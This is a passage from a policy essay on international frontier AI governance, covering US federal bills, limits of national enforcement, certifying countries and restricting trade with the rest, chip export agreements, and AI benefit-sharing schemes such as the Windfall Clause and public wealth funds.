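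All three bills would put federal oversight into law and create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal operations the most and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the July version of that act, which would have prevented states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The act has since changed, and none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. A treaty partner might therefore have to follow federal rules as well as those of California and New York, whose own frontier law takes effect in January 2027.

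Americans also disagree about who should do the testing. The June draft relied on private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes strengthening CAISI instead. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and require independent audits, because they do not trust the companies to write the rules. A protocol could accept any of these arrangements if it defined "independent" strictly enough, for example by forbidding developers to choose their own auditor.

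### Would national enforcement be enough?

The argument for leaving all enforcement to national regulators assumes that a state can detect and stop a violation by its developer, is willing to do so, and treats its favourite company and its own projects like everyone else's. If all three assumptions hold, A's developer will follow the rules without foreign inspectors.

The shutdown in June 2026 is good evidence that the United States can stop a model, but knowing when to stop one is harder. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. Even a well-run regulator will find it easier to prove that a test took place than that the model is safe.

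Governments' unwillingness to enforce is a bigger problem, especially when the company is a national champion. In 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had bribed Saudi officials. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and the office dropped the case. The bribery convention forbids governments to let economic interests or relations with another state influence such cases, but the British government cited national security, and the country's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. Sharp criticism from OECD reviewers helped push Parliament to pass a much stricter bribery law in 2010, but it did not revive the case.

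The United States, the most active enforcer of foreign bribery laws, paused new cases in February 2025 because President Trump thought they put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors resumed four months later under narrower guidelines. If a government will relax enforcement to help ordinary exporters, B has reason to doubt that A would hold back a model that keeps A ahead in AI.

Developers can also weaken a law before anyone enforces it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. A's legislature will hear mostly from the one company the protocol is meant to restrain, though companies are entitled to lobby and regulators need their technical knowledge.

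The argument is weakest for a government's own AI project. A civilian regulator in A is unlikely to fine the defence ministry, and may lack the clearance to know the project exists. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, and the American chemical weapons statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Governments are also important customers of private developers. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and a court issued an injunction. A paper from Fudan University examines the dispute as a case of the state being both customer and overseer. A treaty that relied only on A's regulator would cover the commercial model but might miss a more capable one at an intelligence agency.

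C has a different problem. Its government may be willing to enforce the protocol, but it has nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. If A's developer trains a model in a data centre in C, C's regulator could check little beyond the permits and the electricity bill. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Ziosi and others to set up regional institutes for countries in this position, and expect that institutes would need to recognise each other's test results. The drafters could also follow the chemical weapons treaty and require A to apply its law to its companies abroad, so that both A and C would be responsible for the training run.

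Countries without experts can still control what a company sells to their own people. Just Security reported that when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, its developer, xAI, blocked them in the countries where they were illegal. Such enforcement protects C's residents from a bad product sold in C, but not from a hacker abroad who uses an untested model to attack C's hospitals.

Even if A enforced the protocol perfectly, B would need to know that it had. A's regulator could publish its test results, but B's generals would not take them on trust, and A would not trust B's results either. National law can compel a developer to give access to its own government, but persuading a rival government that this has happened takes evidence from outside the country, or some penalty for a state whose regulator does not do its job.

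## Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

The penalty could be a loss of trade. If B and C bought AI products only from countries with a working regulator, A's developer would lose customers whenever A stopped enforcing the rules, and would soon complain to A's ministers. This is conditional market access, in which countries trade in AI products or inputs only with others that meet the agreed standard. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body determines which countries' regulation meets that standard.

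### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed version of this proposal. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. The IAIO would have no authority over AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so the rules would not cover A's secret projects.

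One version of the standards would require countries to license the training of any model above a compute threshold (for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure), companies that train at large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Each country could choose its own legal means of meeting the standards.

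The IAIO would certify country A, and A's regulator would oversee A's developer. IAIO auditors would read A's statute and judge whether the regulator can reliably enforce it. Trager and colleagues see this division as a way to protect secrets, because foreign inspectors inside a leading company would probably learn how it trains its models. Country C has no regulator capable of overseeing its companies, so it could ask the IAIO to monitor them directly. C's government would impose any penalties.

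The standards could still reveal secrets. If state A's developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the compute threshold should fall, but A would not want to explain why. The IAIO could consider standards that a state recommends without giving technical reasons, though state B would probably suspect a trick.

Two trade rules would make the certificate valuable. Certified countries would ban AI products unless every country in the supply chain had a certificate. If a company in certified country D built a program for reading X-rays on top of a model from uncertified B, A's hospitals could not buy it. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. B would need a certificate to buy chips from A, but A could still refuse to sell them even if B adopted every standard. That makes the offer much less attractive to B.

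*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier and more cautious proposal for an organisation of the same name, concluded that AI called for a body with binding enforcement but that states would not accept one at first. It suggested starting with a forum for debate. Trager and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving enforcement to each state's trade law, and think the IAIO would not need special powers from a treaty. A treaty would still help, because a country that changes its laws to keep access to A's market will want some assurance that A won't change the terms next year.

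### Making leniency the hard option

Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because the punisher bears the cost and everyone else shares the benefit. If one of 20 certified countries stops enforcing its rules and loses its certificate, the other 19 are supposed to ban its AI products, and each would have to pay, say, $50 million a year more for substitutes. One country's ban makes little difference to the offender, which still has 18 other customers, so each government is tempted to leave the ban to the others.

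Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If country E keeps buying from D, it saves $50 million but no longer meets the standard itself, and the remaining 18 countries must stop buying from E. If E sells them $2 billion of AI products a year, it will ban D's products even if it doesn't care what D does. Countries that wanted to spare D would have to work together to change the rule. The difficulty of organising many governments, which normally protects violators, would therefore help keep the ban in place.

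The threat to cut off trade works only while E believes the others would carry it out. The threat is credible if E is small. But if the country that ignores the ban is A, which has the best models and the largest market, the others must choose between trading with A and trading with each other, and many would choose A. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, others could follow, and the agreement might then collapse or survive only in a weaker form. They also expect the strict version to take more political will to launch.

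### Belfield's variant: chips for certified countries only

Software is hard to stop at a border, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting their export. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor companies, data centres and national regulators for compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its parties to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states without international safeguards.

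Only a few states would need to take part at first, because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The main chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because a developer needs each new generation to remain competitive. The restriction would not affect most trade, since the chips it covers make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

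Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would reward chip smuggling and encourage excluded countries to make their own chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could also cause resentment by dividing states into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least give an excluded country a way back in.

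The reply is fair for a country like C that wants to host data centres. It is less convincing for B, because Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. The scheme also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly. Anthropic's report that it trained frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that methods have improved significantly. Chips still give some leverage, since a developer with better methods can train a stronger model with more chips.

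### Aviation and shipping

Civil aviation is the closest working precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each member state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but individual states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum.

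A mild penalty can be effective. When the American regulator downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and Mexico did not regain its rating until September 2023. States can also act at once when they see danger. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport where the plane had taken off.

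Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The audits can explain little of this, because they became compulsory only in 1999. Aircraft, radar and weather forecasts also improved greatly over the same period.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way but has no power to punish them. Instead, ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short, and ships that have called at that country's ports may face long inspections elsewhere. However, an AI model can reach its users without passing through any port where inspectors could check it the way they board a ship and check its lifeboats.

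### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and keeps two public lists of countries with weak controls. A country on the "grey list" has promised to fix its weaknesses within agreed timeframes, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The "blacklist", for more serious cases, still contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar after the October 2026 meeting (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar. Four countries, including Bulgaria and Monaco, left the grey list at that meeting, while Vietnam received a warning for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo,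 Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

Foreign banks react to grey-listing even though it does not formally restrict payments, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and more risk of trouble with their own regulators. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated that inflows of bank money and capital fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after the country leaves the list, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them.

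Other estimates vary widely. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, includes one study that found capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP and another that found up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Several older studies found no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this partly to those studies' use of annual data, which can hide a sudden change, and to banks reacting before the official announcement. Their own analysis focuses on the publication date, so the evidence that listing does some economic harm seems fairly good.

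Evidence that listing reduces crime is much weaker. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure. An IAIO might likewise persuade C to pass an excellent AI law but have no way to tell whether the law made anyone safer.

### Montreal's bans on trade with outsiders

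The Montreal Protocol went further than the financial lists by making trade restrictions a treaty duty. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties unless they objected to the list.

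The parties could exempt a non-party from the bans if its data showed that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and with Article 4. To qualify, a country therefore had to restrict its own trade with other non-parties, which is very close to the IAIO's rule that a country must enforce the bans to be certified. National laws relied on the international finding of compliance. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* (2000), for example, defined a "complying country" as one determined under the protocol to be in full compliance.

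Article 4 also discourages states from accepting only the parts of the treaty that suit them. If a party rejects controls on a particular chemical, the others treat it as a non-party for trade in that chemical. An AI treaty with several protocols could do the same. A country that joined the incident-reporting protocol but refused the testing protocol would lose the testing protocol's trade benefits.

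Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is usually cited as a country that did so because of the trade rules, since it exported cars and electronics to countries that were about to ban products containing CFCs. But poorer members also received money and extra time, and substitutes became cheaper, so nobody can say how much the bans achieved on their own. Trager and colleagues cite a broader study of treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended effects.

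### When does exclusion hurt the excluded more?

In the first case, A and B are certified and C is not. C's companies sell them $2 billion a year of software and customer support, nearly all of it produced with AI. If the ban ends those sales and C's workers and owners can recover 70% of the income elsewhere, C loses $600 million a year, or 0.6% of an economy of $100 billion. A and B pay 5% more for substitutes, or $100 million a year in total, which is negligible if their combined economy is 300 times the size of C's. C also loses access to their chips and models, so it will probably seek certification unless the cost of complying is very high.

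In the next case, B is outside and A and C are inside. B has its own models, makes some of its own chips and sells A $200 billion a year of electronics, cars and other goods made with the help of AI. If B can recover 70% of the income elsewhere, as C did, it loses $60 billion. But A cannot easily replace so large a supplier. If substitutes cost 30% more, A also loses $60 billion, and B can increase that loss by withholding minerals that A's chip industry needs.

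While A and B acted together, C had no alternative to joining them. With B outside, C can either join A's group and give up B's products, or stay with B and use its free models. A might be a better customer, but C would not have to hire a regulator if it stayed with B.

Exclusion therefore works best on a country that depends on the members' market, has no rival group to join and cannot retaliate. C meets these conditions when it faces A and B together. B does not meet them when it faces A, which is a problem because B is the country that builds frontier models. The scheme could still stop C from becoming a haven for developers who want to avoid the rules.

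The size of the group when the bans begin also matters. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only once its parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could not use two-thirds of computing power as its threshold, because the United States would meet it alone by the UN panel's figures. A share of the world's purchases of AI products would better measure how much an outsider stands to lose.

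### Hidden AI and free downloads

Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but nobody can tell from a car's braking software which AI model helped to write it. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to study a ban on these goods, and UNEP's *Decision V/17* records their 1993 conclusion that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage.

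Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to the timber trade, where auditors track certified wood from the forest to the shop, and to new methods for marking digital files. A similar paper trail could work for a company that sells access to a model or builds a product on one, because it has contracts and bills to show an auditor, but it would not catch an engineer who asks a foreign chatbot for help.

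The ozone regime managed without the widest ban, and an AI treaty probably should too. Its bans could cover models, paid access to them and products that need a model to run, and exclude goods made with AI's help. Such bans would be enforceable, but they would put less pressure on B, which earns far more from cars and phones than from selling access to models.

Open-weight models are a harder case. If B's developer publishes its weights, a programmer in A can download them for free, so the developer has no sales in A to lose. A could forbid its companies to use the model in their products or to host it for others, and large companies would mostly obey, but criminals, the users A most worries about, would not. Belfield's variant has an advantage here because export controls on chips can reach the developer before it trains the model. Neither scheme can do anything about weights that are already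 public.

### Would world trade law allow the bans?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to treat one member's goods worse than another's, and a ban on AI products from uncertified countries would do so openly. In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions in the WTO's rules would cover it. (Whether those rules apply to AI at all is debatable, and the appendix assumes that they do.)

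Governments may restrict trade in goods or services when necessary to protect life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext to protect their own industry. A separate agreement on technical rules favours measures that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass if they reduce risk effectively. That condition is hard to meet because AI is difficult to trace. A ban on everything made with uncertified AI would restrict a great deal of trade and still miss most of the products it targeted. The country facing the ban could also argue that the country imposing it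 has a milder alternative, which is to test the models itself and admit the safe ones.

An older dispute over shrimp shows how judges might reason. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way it ran the scheme, partly because it rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when the fishermen had used turtle-safe nets. The United States then accepted different national programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the judges allowed the revised scheme. The IAIO's flexible standards would help it on this point. But if A also had to admit safe models from uncertified countries, those countries would have less reason to seek a certificate.

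The appendix also relies on the national security exception, which lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception applies only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether one of them exists. A government that loses a case can often avoid the consequences by appealing, because the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019 and an appealed ruling stays unresolved. No country has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. Trade law seems to be a reason to design the restrictions carefully, but a smaller obstacle than retaliation by B.

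### Refusal by a large power, and control of the certifier

A and B could each refuse to apply for a certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the system could begin with a few major players, whose trade rules would draw others in. This could work if A and B are both among the first members, but if A begins with its allies, B may organise a rival group with its own certificate.

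The financial precedent gives little reason to expect that large powers would be listed. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has never put it on the blacklist. In 2016, FATF's assessors found that the United States did not meet the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF did not list the country. Lagarda and Verastegui's finding that inflows fall mainly in emerging and developing economies adds to the impression that listing is a tool for countries like C.

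Even if A and B joined, they might try to use the IAIO against each other. B could use audits to look for A's secrets, and A could press for standards that only its own developer meets. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly share interests in nuclear power and aviation but diverge on AI. They suggest an independent organisation, possibly outside the UN. Its board would have seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, and for other states, technical experts and civil society. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly reserves board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology.

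Reserved seats would reassure A and B that the rules won't be written against them, but could make it harder to refuse either of them a certificate. Barring states from voting on their own cases would help, as would publishing the auditors' findings before the board decides. If the board still certified B for political reasons, A could follow the American aviation regulator's example and assess B itself. That would protect A, but B would then assess A itself, and separate national standards would begin to replace the single one.

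C has the most to fear from a biased certifier, because it cannot retaliate. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that financial listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear real costs for laws that change little. The Montreal Protocol gave its poorer members ten extra years to meet the main limits. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO help countries build their regulators, and that it or a separate body share safe AI technology.

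## What could be shared, and who would pay

C would benefit from help with a regulator and access to safe AI, but it would also need money to replace the tax it loses when a model from A takes over work from its call centres. Proposals tend to call all three "benefit sharing", although a free chatbot and a yearly payment cost A very different amounts and leave C with very different choices.

### Money, models and chips

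*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A could share the ingredients of AI (such as computing power, data and training for engineers), access to finished models, or the financial proceeds. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and includes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Under this definition, giving C the weights of a model that helps people build weapons would not count as benefit sharing.

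Revenue sharing is the form of benefit sharing that pays money under a set formula. An example is a rule that A's developer must pay 1% of its sales each year into a fund for other countries. If A's parliament instead votes to give C $50 million for computer science courses, that is ordinary aid, even if the money came from taxing the developer, because parliament can decide to give nothing the next year. The difference matters to C because aid often falls short of what donors are asked to give. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

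Help in kind is useful only where people already have what they need to use it. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, so a discount there could matter a lot. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access and could not use even a free subscription. Chips need electricity and engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. C could spend money on whichever of these it lacks. Money also doesn't directly give anyone access to a dangerous model, although C could use it to buy chips.

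A will probably prefer to give C access to a model rather than money. Free access brings the model's developer new users, some of whom may pay later, and it lets A put pressure on C once C's hospitals depend on the model. A payment gives A much less, unless it persuades C to accept safety rules, which is the purpose of payments in *Sharing the AI Windfall*.

### Why would A owe C anything?

One argument for sharing revenue is that it would compensate for losses. AI from country A will put people in country C out of work and reduce the government's tax revenue. These people did nothing to cause the loss, and A's companies profit from the same change. If those who profit from a change should compensate those who lose from it, A's companies owe C money.

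The last premise is the weak one. C's own factories may once have taken work from A's textile towns, and nobody expected C to pay for it. The usual defence of trade is that people who lose one job find another. AI may never do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply than people, but if it does, that defence fails and the claim for compensation becomes much stronger.

The case for a payment across borders also depends heavily on how much competition A's developer faces, because competition affects the model's price and so which country receives the money. When the company in C replaced its support staff with a cheap model, most of the lost wages stayed in C as profit, which C's government could tax more heavily without asking A for anything. At the higher price, most of the money went to A.

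Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, which works on spreading AI's economic gains, makes another argument in *The Missing Institution*. The essay argues that developers build AI on public data, shared infrastructure and a long history of human knowledge, so every person has a legitimate claim to part of the value. This reasoning also requires that people who contribute to a product are entitled to some of the proceeds, and that everyone should get an equal share because nobody can measure each contribution.

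Both steps are open to challenge. A novelist who has read a thousand novels owes their authors no royalties. Contributions to AI are also unequal, since someone whose language hardly appears online has contributed very little text. If payments followed contributions, C might get less per person than A. A defender can reply that human knowledge belongs to everybody equally, but then drug companies and publishers should pay into the fund too. The argument seems to be a better case for charging developers for data than for a global payment.

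The third argument is that some of the new income from AI should go where it does the most good. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and AI may produce a great deal of new income. This argument doesn't require A to have done anything wrong or taken anything from C. The same reasoning applies to income from oil or banking, which is an objection to singling out AI. A practical reply is that people may find it easier to agree to share income that nobody has earned yet.

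Recipients have their own objections to the language of sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that the word "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They add that in global health, poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic resources under international agreements but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. C's ministers might reasonably ask for a formula and a payment date before they discuss principles.

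### Do the gains spread anyway?

Some evidence supports the view that A need not pay because trade and falling prices will bring C the benefits. Dennis and colleagues report that people in over 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. They calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its paid interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling rapidly.

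Yelizarova cites a less encouraging forecast by the consultancy PwC, in which AI adds $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 but only $1.7 trillion of it, or 11%, goes to the global South outside China. Forecasts like this are rough. A stronger reason for concern is that cheap AI can hurt people who sell the same work, even as it helps people who buy it. When the price of a customer-support model halves, a company that uses it saves money, but its remaining support staff become more likely to lose their jobs. Falling prices are therefore a good reason not to subsidise chatbots, but they don't justify ignoring lost wages.

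A more serious worry is that payments will discourage investment. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $120 billion. The average return is $12 billion, so the project is worth trying. A 20% levy on the $110 billion profit would take $22 billion if the project succeeded and refund nothing if it failed. The average return would fall to $9.8 billion, less than the cost, and investors would refuse. With a 10% levy, the average return would be $10.9 billion, and they might still go ahead. C could also lose if the levy stopped a model that would have led to a malaria vaccine.

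### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), is designed to avoid this problem by requiring almost nothing from developers until their profits are enormous. Long before then, a developer would sign a binding contract to donate part of any such profits to a separate body, the "distributor", which would spend the money for the general good.

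The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration.

| Yearly profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
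| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World product is now roughly $120 trillion. If A's developer made a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that, it would owe:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
- 1% of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion, which is $240 billion

The total is $250.8 billion, a little over 10% of the profit. No company has ever come close to a profit that large. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above the first band, and they found no company in history that had reached the third.

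Today the clause would yield nothing. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Even if they were one company with no costs, its profit would be below the $120 billion at which payments start. Fortune (January 2026) described most companies that only build AI models as hugely unprofitable, and Anthropic had told investors that it expected to break even by the end of 2028. A single company that made a profit of $240 billion would owe $1.2 billion, or 0.5% of that profit.

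These low payments might persuade a company to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of making a $5 trillion profit every year from 2060. After discounting for the delay and the long odds, they valued its promise at about $650 million, not vastly more than the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain goodwill, hire researchers more easily and face less risk of hostile laws. American company directors have to justify a gift as good for the company, and a small expected cost makes that easier.

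But the promise becomes more expensive as the company's prospects improve, so the companies most likely to owe something have the least reason to sign. In the one prominent experiment, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause acts too late. It describes a company that controls an unprecedented share of the world's output and distributes less than 2% of its profits among billions of people, many of whom have lost their jobs to its products. That percentage is fair, since a company whose profit equals exactly 1% of world product would donate only 0.9% of it. Higher rates would increase the donation but would not fix the imbalance of power, which is why Noema's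 *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues for spreading the ownership of capital in advance.

### What to charge

Another reason Yelizarova doubts the clause is that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all subsidiaries together, wherever they were earned. This would stop a company from avoiding the clause simply by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the company could still spend the money before it became profit.

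A treaty could charge something else. The examples below use two imaginary years for A's developer. In the lean year it has sales of $50 billion and costs of $55 billion, including $30 billion for computing. In the boom year it has sales of $500 billion and a profit of $200 billion, spends $200 billion on computing and pays its shareholders $50 billion in dividends. The rates below are arbitrary, so the sizes of the payments matter less than whether the developer pays anything in the lean year.

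| Base and rate | Measuring it | Avoiding it | Lean year | Boom year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue | Easy for a company that sells only AI | Fairly hard, except by bundling AI with other products | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% of profit | Harder, because it depends on what counts as a cost | Easy, by moving profit abroad or reinvesting | Nothing | $20 billion |
| 25% of excess profit (above 10% of revenue) | Hardest, because states must also agree on a normal return | Easy, in the same ways | Nothing | $37.5 billion |
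| 5% of the shares | Easy if the shares trade publicly | Hard once the company has handed them over | No cash, but the shares have a value | $2.5 billion in dividends |
| 2% of spending on computing | Fairly easy in large data centres | Possible, by moving data centres or training more efficiently | $0.6 billion | $4 billion |

If the developer spent all of its boom-year profit on researchers and training runs, the payments on profit and excess profit would fall to zero, but the payment on revenue would still be $10 billion. This is a strong argument for basing payments on revenue if the fund has to start soon.

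A revenue charge has its own drawbacks. It adds to the losses of unprofitable developers, and developers will try to pass it on to customers. If the price rises by the full 2%, the company in C that pays $200,000 a year for its support model will pay $4,000 more, so C will be paying for part of its own benefit. It is also hard to determine how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI. A charge on excess profit takes less from struggling companies and more from those with little competition, whose high prices did C the most harm.

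Open-weight models would avoid most of these charges. B's developer earns little or nothing from people who download its weights, so there is hardly any revenue, profit or dividend to share. A charge on computing would fall on whoever runs the model, but that might be a hospital in C. The charge would also raise less money as training methods improved.

Shares avoid the argument over what counts as profit. They give the fund a legal claim on the company's future value. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a version in which a non-profit would receive shares only once profits became extreme. Yelizarova cautions that governments would have to act early and guess correctly where the money will end up, which may be with chipmakers, cloud providers or companies that automate their office work. The fund would also have no income unless the developer paid dividends or the fund sold shares.

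No single base meets every need, so the treaty could combine two. It could charge a small percentage of revenue from the start and a higher percentage of excess profit, and deduct the revenue charge from the profit charge. In the boom year, A's developer would pay $10 billion on its revenue and another $27.5 billion on its excess profit. In the lean year, it would still pay $1 billion.

### The funds that companies and politicians now propose

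Company shares have attracted the most political interest in the United States. In April 2026, OpenAI called for taxes on automation and a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the ideas as "early and exploratory". By July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own donation at 1% to 5%.

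Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the public ten times as much, half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend, or $350 billion a year, to pay every American about $1,000. If the other shareholders received the same dividend, the companies would pay out $700 billion a year. That is seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in Todd's count, so most of the money would have to come from larger companies.

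Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers taxes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that he suggested taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. He has told billionaires that they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they oppose a good version of such a tax.

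Companies may also have self-interested reasons. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns shares in a developer has a reason to regulate it leniently. If A owned half of its developer, a safety test that delayed a model and cost the shareholders $1 billion would cost A's treasury $500 million. A small stake would create a smaller conflict of interest, and B would be right to ask about it before trusting A's regulator.

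The American funds would send C nothing. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*, Sanders argues that developers built AI from the intellectual and creative work of all humanity, but only Americans would get the money. Divided among all 8.2 billion people, the same $350 billion would be about $43 each, which is probably why politicians who have to win American elections don't propose it. A treaty could still build on a national fund, for instance by requiring A to pass on a tenth of the dividends. On a 5% stake in the boom year, that would be $250 million.

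### When a promise becomes a state's duty

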